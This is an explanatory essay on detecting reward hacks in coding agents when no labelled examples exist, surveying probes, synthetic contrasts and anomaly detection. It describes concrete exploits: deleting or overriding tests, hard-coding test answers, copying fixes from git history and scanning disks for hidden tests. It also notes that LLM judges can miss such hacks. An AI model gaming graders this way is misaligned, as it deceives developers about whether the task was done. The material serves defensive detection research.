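# Detecting novel reward hacking when no labelled examples of the hack exist

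## What a novel reward hack is and what a detector can learn from

Reward hacking is behaviour that satisfies an automatic grader without doing the task the grader is meant to check. It arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To catch reward hacking, a developer can build a detector, a program that reads the record of an attempt and estimates whether the attempt was a hack. Detectors usually learn from labelled examples. A novel hack, one that nobody has catalogued, is hard to detect because no labelled examples of it exist.

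### How a coding agent earns its reward

A coding agent is a large language model connected to a program that lets it act. The model reads the task, makes a tool call such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer without a tool call. A rollout is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, code and results. The policy is the model being trained.

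Most of the tasks come from real software history. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers search public repositories for bugs that somebody later fixed. They rewind the repository to a commit (a saved snapshot) from before the fix, give the agent the bug report, and hold back a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes two groups of tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this type. Tests in the first group failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and should still pass after it. A patch that passes both groups earns the reward.

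A policy can pass the tests without fixing the bug. It can edit or delete the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program exit early with a success status. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a coding environment where the model's solution can replace the grader's test function by defining a function with the same name. A hacked solution can then receive the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces both.

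A subtler exploit, which involves no tampering, is to copy the bug fix from the repository's history. That history is kept in a program called git, and developers usually build a training task by copying the whole repository and resetting it to the older commit. Resetting only moves a pointer, so the later commits, including the fix, stay on the disk unless someone removes them. An agent can list every commit, find one whose message matches the bug report, and copy its changes. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a rollout published by the coding-tool company Cursor in which the agent displayed the fixing commit with `git show` and applied it with `git cherry-pick`. Better hidden tests would not have caught this, because the copied patch is the genuine fix and the hack shows only in the record of the agent's actions.

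Several training environments have had this flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large training run, found that two public collections of training tasks, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included the full Git history, so running `git log --all` revealed the fix. A third collection, SWE-smith, planted each bug as an uncommitted change, so one Git command restored the original code.

The exploit is also not obvious to a reader who does not expect it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a paper on finding unknown misbehaviour without labels, describes a rollout in which an agent ran `git log` to retrieve the fix. The researchers showed this action to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess conduct. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rated it non-suspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step", but flagged it when the researchers added a description of the known exploit.

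One rollout with one judge is only anecdotal evidence, and Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found an LLM judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks. But history mining is ambiguous, and the judge's first answer was understandable because engineers read commit logs every day. Gui counts a plain `git log --all` as honest work even when it happens to show later commits. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, allow an agent to inspect the starting commit and its ancestors but not to look for future commits. They also class writing out a fix remembered from training data as an exploit, whereas Gui treats it as honest. What any detector counts as a hack therefore depends on how its labellers defined one.

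### Degrees of novelty

"Novel" can mean three things here, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The mildest form of novelty is a familiar hack on a new problem, as when an agent that copied a fix in one repository copies another fix in a different one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) shows that cheating readily carries over to new problems. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A detector that has learned the trick, rather than the names of particular files, should still recognise it.

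A new variant of a known hack is harder to detect. Gui describes how models escalate when the ordinary git branches don't contain a fix. They search git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to, and then search the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code or for the hidden tests. A rule that matches `git log` misses both steps, even though the models are still trying to find an existing answer.

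A hack is novel to a detector if the detector's training data contains no labelled example of that kind of hack. Suppose all of a detector's examples show edited tests and hard-coded answers, and the detector is run on an agent that leaves the tests alone and submits a correct patch taken from the git history. Nothing in the submitted code resembles the examples. A hack can be novel in this sense however old it is. NIST, the US standards agency, has already described agents searching git history on SWE-bench Verified, but the trick is still novel to any detector whose training data lacks it.

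Whether a hack counts as a new kind depends on how finely one divides hacks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merges eleven public datasets under six headings: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. Its "evaluation gaming" category covers both hard-coding answers and extracting answer keys. Under that scheme, copying a fix from history looks like a variant of something a detector may well have seen. One of the eleven sources, the TRACE benchmark of Deshpande and colleagues, has 54 subcategories, and under a scheme that fine the same behaviour could easily be a new kind. A claim that a detector generalises to "unseen hacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its testers drew the categories.

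### Current models still look for the leaked answer

Developers have been closing the known leaks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later commits from the repositories, grading each patch in a separate environment, and giving zero reward to passing submissions that a model-based judge classifies as hacks. Gui's experiment, from November 2026, suggests that the behaviour often persists after the answers are gone.

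Gui chose 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, drawn from a private collection that shares no tasks with the public benchmarks, and ran each model three times on each. The environment had no network access, the agents could read but not modify it, and its git history contained no future commits, so there was no existing solution to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, and at least one of the eight models in the main comparison did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. On a kernel bug, one DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at the starting commit and that the fix might still be present. It searched for orphaned commits, tried the network and scanned the disk before settling on its own plan.

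These are attempts, and a search that finds nothing is not yet strictly a reward hack, because it does not satisfy the grader. Ludwig and colleagues distinguish attempts from successes, and the two rates can differ widely. With the network off, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted a shortcut in 56.6% of its rollouts on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, and succeeded in none.

Gui interprets the searching as a habit that models acquired in training environments that did leak. The leaks listed in *Avalon-M1* make that plausible, but Gui inferred it from finished models and did not observe their training. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. Its only suspicious pattern was querying installed packages on a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. But when Jain audited the same model at its maximum effort setting, it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions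 on SWE-bench Pro. Most of that retrieval was from the open web, which Gui had blocked, and git-history mining appeared in 9% of the 731 rollouts. A low rate of hacking in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and Jain notes that the rate also depends on the prompt.

Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models or the Qwen family, but Ludwig and colleagues tested one Qwen model, which attempted shortcuts in about 90% of rollouts on SWE-bench Multilingual, with or without network access. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. When Ludwig and colleagues told agents to build their own solutions, attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. But their instruction lists the forbidden channels, including upstream sources,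 future commits and local caches, so it cannot include channels that nobody has noticed yet.

### What a developer has to work with

There are four views on how to build a detector for such a case, and each requires different data. The first is that made-up hacks can teach a detector to recognise real ones. The second is that examples of honest work are enough, because a hack will stand out from them. The third is that honest examples must be combined with a large pool of unlabelled rollouts that already contains the unknown hacks. The fourth is that a judge or a human reviewer can look for general signs of cheating without any training examples.

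| Data | What it contains | Views that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Known hacks | Labelled rollouts of kinds already caught, such as edited tests | None requires them; they train an ordinary detector for the old kinds |
| Made-up hacks | Hacks written or prompted on purpose, often paired with an honest attempt at the same task (a synthetic contrast) | Made-up hacks |
| Clean set | Rollouts that someone has verified to be honest work | Honest work; unlabelled rollouts; made-up hacks, for the honest half of each pair |
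| Unlabelled rollouts | Whatever the policy produces, with hacks and honest work in unknown proportion | Unlabelled rollouts; general signs, as material to search |

Public data exist for some of these rows. Quan and colleagues record whether the behaviour in each example arose without an explicit instruction to hack or was elicited deliberately. Their sources include School of Reward Hacks, which pairs hacking responses with clean ones.

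The clean set is the easiest row to take for granted. A rollout can pass the tests without being clean, as the copied fix shows. It can also pass an LLM judge if the judge treats history mining as routine. A clean set selected by these checks would then include the hack the detector is supposed to find, labelled as honest.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each rollout a score *s*, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and the developer flags every rollout that scores at or above some threshold. Recall is the share of hacks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts flagged. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest rollout, with ties counting half.

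AUROC = P(*s*(hack) > *s*(honest)) + ½ P(*s*(hack) = *s*(honest))

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a detector scores ten rollouts, eight honest and two hacks. The honest ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. In the one that scores 0.80, the agent read many old commits for good reasons, as an engineer might. The hack that deleted a test scores 0.90, and the one that copied a fix from the commit history scores 0.50.

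At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags both hacks and two of the eight honest rollouts, so recall is 2/2 = 1 and the false-positive rate is 2/8 = 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.70 halves the false-positive rate to 1/8 = 0.125, but the detector misses the copied fix and recall drops to 1/2. The AUROC compares each hack with each honest rollout, which makes 16 pairs. The deleted test scores higher than all eight honest rollouts and the copied fix scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. This pooled AUROC averages 1.0 for the familiar hack and 0.75 for the unfamiliar one, so it can hide a detector's weakness on unfamiliar hacks.

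Quan and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples. Qwen 3.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean examples, while GPT-5 Nano reached 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35.3% at the same threshold. For the four strongest models with full coverage, recall was 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on the two collections of multi-step tool-using rollouts, the kind of data coding agents produce, than on the other sources. They caution that task, length and type of hack changed along with the format, so no single cause of the drop has been established.

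### Where the four views part

The views disagree on four points:

- Transfer: it is uncertain whether a detector can recognise a kind of hack that is absent from its training data, or only close relatives of what it has seen.
- Change during training: the policy's honest work and its hacks both shift as it learns, and *hacktrace* (2026) points out that using a monitor as a training signal alters the very behaviour the monitor must detect.
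- Rarity: when hacks make up only a small share of rollouts, a false-positive rate that looks low can still bury the few real hacks under false alarms.
- Missed hacks: recall is hard to estimate for hacks that nobody has found, which is why AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its own monitor as lower bounds.

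## The view that made-up hacks teach a detector to recognise real ones

A developer who has no example of a particular hack can still produce examples of other hacks, either by writing them or by prompting a model to cheat. Researchers who train detectors on these examples expect some of what the detector learns to carry over to new hacks. Editing a test, hard-coding an answer and copying a fix from the git history look different, but in each case the model takes a shortcut instead of doing the task, and it may represent that fact internally. If these shortcuts share a pattern in the text or in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text), a classifier could learn the pattern from made-up hacks and recognise it in hacks that nobody anticipated.

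### What different hacks might share

Part of the evidence comes from training models to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The team fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

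Training GPT-OSS on some hacks made it more likely to try others, as one would expect if hacks had something in common. The Qwen result suggests that this common element is weak in some models. Neither result shows that a classifier can detect it, because EleutherAI measured only the models' behaviour.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for signs of reward hacking in the model's activations. They argue that written reasoning can omit or sanitise the computation behind a decision, so a monitor should read the computation itself. In their experiments, signals associated with hacking often appeared early in the reasoning and persisted, though in Qwen they rose towards the end. They consider this consistent with "a broader internal policy shift rather than a localized decision". A detector that could recognise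 such a shift would not need to know the particular hack.

### Building the contrasts

School of Reward Hacks, one source of synthetic contrasts, contains hacks that respond to harmless requests stating how the answer will be graded. In one example, the user asks for a thank-you note and says the score will count phrases such as "thank you" and "grateful". The response repeats those words over and over. In a coding example, the user asks for a function that recognises palindromes and lists four test cases. The hack compares the input with each test string and returns the listed answer, whereas an honest solution would compare the letters from both ends.

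Hacks this crude may teach a detector little about subtle ones. The researcher Jozdien generated more realistic hacks by instructing a language model to write code that looks right at first glance but will probably fail, with a fallback that returns the expected test answers. The model was also told to give reasoning that a reader could take as innocent. In the example that guides the model, the task is to choose *k* numbers whose sum comes closest to a target. The reasoning is to search exactly for groups of two or three, but to use a quick approximation for larger groups because an exact search would be slow. This resembles an ordinary engineering compromise, which makes it a more realistic imitation of a hack but also makes it less certain that it should be labelled as one.

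*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced the TRACE benchmark and describes a method for generating synthetic coding rollouts at scale. In its tests, language models had much more trouble recognising hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code. A generator that mostly produces visible hacks would therefore give a detector few examples of the harder kind to learn from.

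Another method is to give a model permission to cheat and collect what it does. The prompts in *hacktrace* told Qwen3-8B to make the tests print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. In one version, the agent could rewrite both the tests and the solution. In the other, it could change only the solution, and the prompt said that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. The researchers added this permission because an earlier prompt, which said only that the tests were read-only, produced no cheating in 160 rollouts.

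A model given permission to cheat doesn't always do so, so the same prompt yields both hacks and honest attempts, often on the same problem. A judge can then separate the hacks from the honest attempts. Both come from the same model under the same instructions, which is harder to arrange when someone writes the hacks by hand.

### Fitting a text classifier and a probe

A text classifier first turns each rollout into a list of numbers, *x*. TF-IDF, a simple method, counts words and adjacent pairs of words and gives less weight to those that appear in many documents. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each entry in the list:

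P(hack | *x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *w* · *x* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. Fitting sets *w* and *b* so that the labelled hacks get high probabilities and the honest rollouts get low ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. A term that appears mostly in hacks gets a positive weight.

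A probe is a small classifier that takes its numbers from the model's activations instead of from the text. At every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of Qwen3-8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe picks one layer and averages its vectors over the *T* tokens of the rollout:

*x* = (1/*T*) Σ *h*ₜ

The developer then averages *x* over all the hacks to get μ_hack, and over all the honest rollouts to get μ_honest. Their difference is a direction, *w* = μ_hack − μ_honest, and the score of a new rollout is *s* = *w* · *x*.

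Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the mean was (3, 1) for hacks and (1, 1) for honest work. The direction is the difference between the means, (2, 0). The midpoint between the means, (2, 1), scores 4, which we could use as the threshold. A new rollout at (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe flags it. Its unusual second number has no effect on the score, because the mean of that number was the same for both classes in the training data.

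Logistic regression can also find the direction. Unlike a difference of means, it accounts for how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. But with thousands of weights and few examples, it can fit chance patterns in the data. With either method, the developer normally sets the threshold using honest rollouts kept out of training, for instance at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

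Averaging over the whole rollout can dilute the signal from a hack that occupies one line of a long answer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that probes on average or last-token activations were highly sensitive to response length, so it uses a probe that learns which tokens matter. One of the probes in *hacktrace* scores every token and averages the eight highest scores.

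### Why both attempts should share a problem

Models tend to cheat more on some problems than on others, so a detector can do well by learning to recognise the problem, without learning anything about cheating.

A detector can get a high AUROC by recognising which problems are hard, even if it can't tell a hack from an honest attempt at the same problem. For example, an easy problem might have one hack and nine honest rollouts, and a hard problem nine hacks and one honest rollout. A detector that gives every rollout on the hard problem a score of 1 and every rollout on the easy problem a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 rollouts. Within each problem its AUROC is 0.5, because every rollout gets the same score.

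Pairing removes this advantage. As a rough approximation, treat a rollout's activations as a sum of a part *c* that comes from the problem, a part *v* that appears only in hacks, and noise ε:

*x* = *c* + *y* *v* + ε, with *y* = 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work

If both attempts address the same problem, subtracting one from the other cancels *c*, and the average difference over many pairs approaches *v*. But *v* includes everything that consistently differs between the two sides, so if the made-up hacks are shorter, contain more comments or come from a different model, those differences end up in *v* too.

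Evaluation needs as much care as training. The main measure in *hacktrace* is within-problem AUROC, which compares hacks only with honest rollouts on the same problem, then averages over problems with equal weight. The researchers also split the data by problem, so no test problem appears in training.

### Activation monitoring and the meaning of "unseen"

Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned a control version and a hacking version of each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. They trained the control version on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the hacking version on School of Reward Hacks. Both versions answered the same prompts at test time, which controls for the topic of the request.

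The monitor reads activations from the model's last four layers at every token. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features, and logistic regression uses these features to estimate the probability that the activations came from the hacking version of the model. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

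The training labels record which version of the model wrote the text. An honest answer from the hacking version is therefore labelled a hack, and the classifier can succeed by recognising any habit that version picked up from School of Reward Hacks, including a writing style. To check the monitor against actual behaviour, the researchers compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. For versions trained on any hacking data, F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.961.

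The monitor was also run on "unseen" versions of the same models, which had been fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. It had learned only from the versions with none and with 100%. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples, although it levelled off in Qwen. Every mixture drew on the same two datasets, so the unseen versions involved new proportions but no new kind of hack.

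A follow-up, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied agents in simulated household and shopping environments. It found that models fine-tuned on School of Reward Hacks could carry the tendency to hack over into their choice of actions, especially when the environment offered a way to game the reward. This supports the idea that made-up hacks and agentic ones have something in common. The paper concluded that activations alone were not enough to mitigate the behaviour, so its monitors also used the context of each decision.

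### Labelling attempts or successes

In *hacktrace*, each rollout has its own label. Qwen3-8B worked on programming-contest problems for up to three turns and received test results between turns. The released dataset contains 173,561 rollouts. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of them from the problem, the original and final tests, the final code and the results of running it. The other 36,661 had failed the visible tests without changing them, so a rule labelled them negative. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the judge on 95.9% of an earlier pool of 107,035 rollouts, and a human annotator with help from a language model agreed on 97.0% of a sample of 305.

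The researchers gave every rollout two labels. The attempt label is positive if the final files show hard-coded outputs, tampering with tests, special treatment of the test inputs, or another way around the evaluation. The success label also requires the rollout to pass the visible tests and fail at least one hidden test. The researchers want a monitor to catch failed attempts too, because an agent that deletes one failing test has done the same thing whether or not another test then fails.

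The choice of label made a large difference. The table shows five detectors' within-problem AUROC for ranking attempts to hack above honest work on problems with editable tests.

| Detector | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF text classifier | 0.946 | 0.331 |
| Features of the final code and tests | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| Combined probes on average and last-token activations | 0.962 | 0.303 |
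| Probe on the eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Probes on activations from re-reading the final files | 0.998 | 0.133 |

At 0.133, the detector usually gave an attempted hack a lower score than an honest rollout on the same problem.

The label counts may explain this result. In the training rollouts with editable tests, only 294 of 11,003 attempts met the definition of success. Training on successes therefore labelled the other 10,709 attempts as negatives, which teaches a classifier to treat an edited test as a sign of a negative. Where the tests were read-only, 12,036 of 15,326 attempts succeeded, so the attempt and success labels mostly agreed, and the gap between the detectors was smaller. The reversal also appeared with Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who makes up hacks and keeps only those that fool the grader as positives risks the same result if the failed hacks are labelled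 honest.

Both labels would probably miss a fix copied from the git history, because it passes the hidden tests and its final files look like ordinary good work.

### How accurate the detector is, and what it reads

The best detector in *hacktrace* that needs no extra pass through the language model adds three scores from activations to one from features of the final files. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.997, averaged over the 239 test problems that had both attempts and honest rollouts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 99% of the shortcuts. Monitoring added about 8 milliseconds, because the detector reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

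A detector could reach most of that accuracy without activations. Features of the final files alone scored 0.985, against 0.987 for the best single activation probe. The file features gave a better ranking than the activations when the agent could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981) and a worse one when it could not (0.973 against 0.997).

A detector using a smaller set of features, which described only how the tests changed, failed on another kind of hack. It scored 0.988 on problems with editable tests, where almost every shortcut modified them. On problems with read-only tests it scored exactly 0.500, because the tests never changed and every rollout had the same features. The probes did well on both groups, but their training data included both, so their scores don't show that they would recognise hard-coding after learning only from edited tests.

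The researchers also used the detector as a penalty in reinforcement learning. If *R* is 1 when the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, the policy receives:

reward = *R* − λψ

The weight λ determines whether a detected shortcut receives more reward than an honest failure. A passing shortcut with a detector score of 1 receives 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of 0 receives 0. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut still receives 0.5, so training continues to favour it over honest failure. At λ = 2 it receives −1, which is less than the honest failure receives.

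The results fit this arithmetic. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. With λ at 0.5, 81% of passing solutions were still cheats after 120 training steps. GPT-5.4 labelled these solutions and the detector's training data, so a shortcut it overlooks could escape both the detector and the evaluation. The hidden tests are a partial check on this. The share of attempts that were honest and also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%. A policy can also adapt to such a penalty in ways that make the detector less accurate.

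### Learning the disguise instead of the hack

The main objection to synthetic contrasts is that a classifier may learn to recognise how the hacks were made rather than the hacking itself. Hacks written by one language model may share phrases, formatting or length that real hacks lack. If the prompt permitted cheating, the activations may reflect that permission. In either case, the detector could have an excellent AUROC on made-up data but fail on a model that cheats without permission.

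Giving both sides of a contrast the same prompt removes the most obvious version of the problem, because a probe cannot then separate them by whether the prompt permits cheating. *hacktrace* does this within each of its two environments. It also compares hacks with honest rollouts that had the same problem and the same number of turns, because a probe could otherwise use the length of the exchange to identify hacks. The best single probe on generation activations still reached 0.984.

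A simple text classifier can show whether the data contain surface cues that a more complex detector could also use. Here, word counts alone largely separated the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.953, so such cues exist. Some of them are legitimate, since a hard-coded answer has to appear somewhere in the code. The result does not establish which cues a probe depends on.

A more direct control is to remove the permission and run the same detector again. *hacktrace* reports this control in its appendix, using 4,000 new rollouts on the read-only test problems. The prompt still included the instruction to make the tests print "ALL PASS", but no longer contained "by any means necessary" or presented hard-coding as acceptable. Shortcuts fell from about 22% of rollouts to 0.9%, which left 37 cases on ten problems. At the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the main test set, the probes flagged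 0.1% to 0.4% of the honest rollouts and caught 70% to 87% of the shortcuts.

In a second pool of 3,040 rollouts, the agent could still edit the tests, and the missing permission made little difference to its behaviour. It took shortcuts in 19.5% of rollouts, compared with 16.3% in the original test data. The same probes caught 76% to 96% of the shortcuts and flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of the honest rollouts.

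These pools are good evidence that the probes detect more than permission to cheat. They are weaker evidence that the probes can detect novel hacks, because the model, the problems and the types of shortcut all stayed the same. The researchers also do not treat the result from 37 cases as a precise estimate of accuracy. A stricter control would leave an entire source of data out of training, so that both its style and its hacks are new to the probes.

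### Hacks that arose without prompting

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* comes closer to testing detection of real hacks. It trained Qwen3-4B in three environments where hacks emerged during reinforcement learning, without prompts or fine-tuning to encourage them. For each environment, it built one probe from outside data showing a related bad behaviour and another from labelled examples of the hack.

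| Hack that emerged | Outside training data | AUROC, outside data | AUROC, examples of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the test function in a coding task | Deception, including sycophancy and deliberate underperformance | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Sycophantic answers elicited by prompts | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Inventing facts in a biography | Labelled hallucinations | 0.68 | 0.92 |

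All three outside probes did better than guessing. The coding result supports the view because a probe trained on deceptive answers usually ranked a programming hack above honest code. But the researchers had first dropped deception datasets that generalised poorly to the others, so the 0.84 partly reflects how they selected the training data.

The medical result is harder to reconcile with the view. The made-up behaviour and the natural one were both called sycophancy, yet the sycophancy probe had the lowest AUROC of the three. A plausible imitation of a behaviour can evidently differ a lot from what a model learns to do for reward. None of the outside probes was trained on synthetic coding hacks, which might transfer to coding better than general deception does.

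Thresholds transferred less reliably than rankings. The researchers set the coding probe to flag 5% of honest examples in its own validation data. On the coding task, it flagged 9.6% of honest responses and caught 51% of the hacks. When they raised the validation rate to 10%, it flagged 39.7% of honest responses on the coding task and caught 88% of the hacks. A developer can correct the false-positive rate using honest responses from the new environment, but needs hacks from that environment to measure recall.

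## The view that examples of honest work are enough

Made-up hacks cover only the tricks that somebody thought of, or that a model tried when it had permission to cheat. Nobody can list the hacks that a future policy will find, but a developer can sample honest work, verify it and describe what it normally looks like. A hack skips some of the work the task requires, so it should differ from honest work in some way. A developer can build a detector that flags any departure from honest work without knowing how a hack will differ, and can set its threshold using only held-out honest rollouts.

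This approach is a form of anomaly detection, which typically trains on normal examples alone (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, covers several ways to describe normal data. Some methods fit a probability distribution to it, some train a model to reconstruct normal examples and flag whatever it reconstructs badly, and some measure how far a new example lies from a typical one. The survey mainly covers out-of-distribution detection, the closely related problem of recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories in the training data. Much of the theory behind detectors trained only on normal examples comes from that field.

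### From a density to a distance

The developer again describes each rollout by a list of features, *x*, such as the number of files the agent opened or the model's activations. The developer then fits a probability density *p*(*x*) to the clean set and flags any rollout whose density is below a threshold.

The usual choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several dimensions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The logarithm of the density is:

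log *p*(*x*) = *C* − ½ (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

The constant *C* is the same for every rollout, so only the second term affects the ranking. A low density therefore means a large value of:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is the number of standard deviations from the mean when there is only one feature. With several features, it also accounts for the correlations between them, so a departure that follows their usual relationship counts for less than one of the same size that breaks it.

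Suppose the two features are the number of files the agent opened, *a*, and the length of its reasoning, *b*. We standardise both on the clean set, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because bigger tasks usually need more of both. The formula becomes:

*D*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

| Rollout | Files | Reasoning | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
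|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack with little reasoning | 0 | −2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Honest work on a hard task | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| Honest work with unusually long reasoning | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Hack that resembles average work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By ordinary distance, the honest hard task looks far more unusual than the first hack. The Mahalanobis distance helps by accounting for correlation. By that measure the hack looks slightly more unusual than the honest task, because opening an ordinary number of files with so little reasoning breaks the usual pattern.

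But the two scores are nearly equal. If the clean data are Gaussian, 1% of honest rollouts score above 3.03, so a detector with that threshold flags both. A threshold of 3.25 would separate them, but the developer has no example of the hack to use in choosing it. The third rollout has the same score as the hack because the formula gives equal weight to too much reasoning and too little. The last hack has the lowest possible score because it doesn't differ from honest work in either feature.

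### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Researchers tried anomaly detection on reward hacking before coding agents were common. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies in simulations with flawed rewards. In one simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a highway and earned reward for high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Small policies merged the cars, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left their passengers stuck. The behaviour changed abruptly as the policies grew, so extrapolating from smaller policies would not have predicted it.

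The team built a benchmark, Polynomaly, from the traffic simulations and a simulation of COVID restrictions. A detector receives one trusted policy, which humans have verified as acceptable, and must decide whether each other policy is acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and repeatedly compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as:

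*H* = ½ Σ (√*p* − √*q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action, and the sum runs over all actions. If the trusted policy merges with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy does the reverse, *H* is 0.4. When the policies agree, *H* is 0. The detector then takes the average or the range of *H* over the rollout.

Each of the three detectors in the main comparison had an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one of the five tasks. On the COVID task, the detector based on the range of Hellinger distances had an AUROC of 0.881, while the one based on average Jensen-Shannon divergence had 0.452, which is worse than guessing. On a traffic task where the reward covered only part of the road, the second detector did better, at 0.746 against 0.571. A developer with no labelled hacks would not have known which detector to use. The estimates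 are also rough, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

A more capable honest policy would also act differently from the trusted one, so a large difference does not prove hacking. Pan and colleagues suggested including a detector based on this difference in the training objective, but warned that the policy would then optimise against it.

### Unusual processing behind ordinary output

Later work on language models used mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that come from unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look normal. This method could expose a copied bug fix if retrieving an answer and working one out involve different computations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trace the idea to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano.

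Testing this view requires a model with two known ways of producing answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The team created 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which gave 96 quirky models.

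They trained their anomaly detector only on Alice's easy questions. They trained a probe on each layer to predict whether an answer was correct, then collected the probes' outputs into one list per question. They fitted a Gaussian to these lists and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from it. The test was to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so the honest test cases were also harder than the training questions.

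The average AUROC was 0.94 or 0.95 with the better probes, and AUROC reached 1 on the multiplication task. It was lower on datasets where the models had not learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently. On a task about who wrote which book, for example, most probes scored 0.78 to 0.88. These are strong results for a detector trained without any anomalies. But Mallen and colleagues note that choosing a threshold could be difficult, because a detector fitted to easy honest questions must also accept hard ones.

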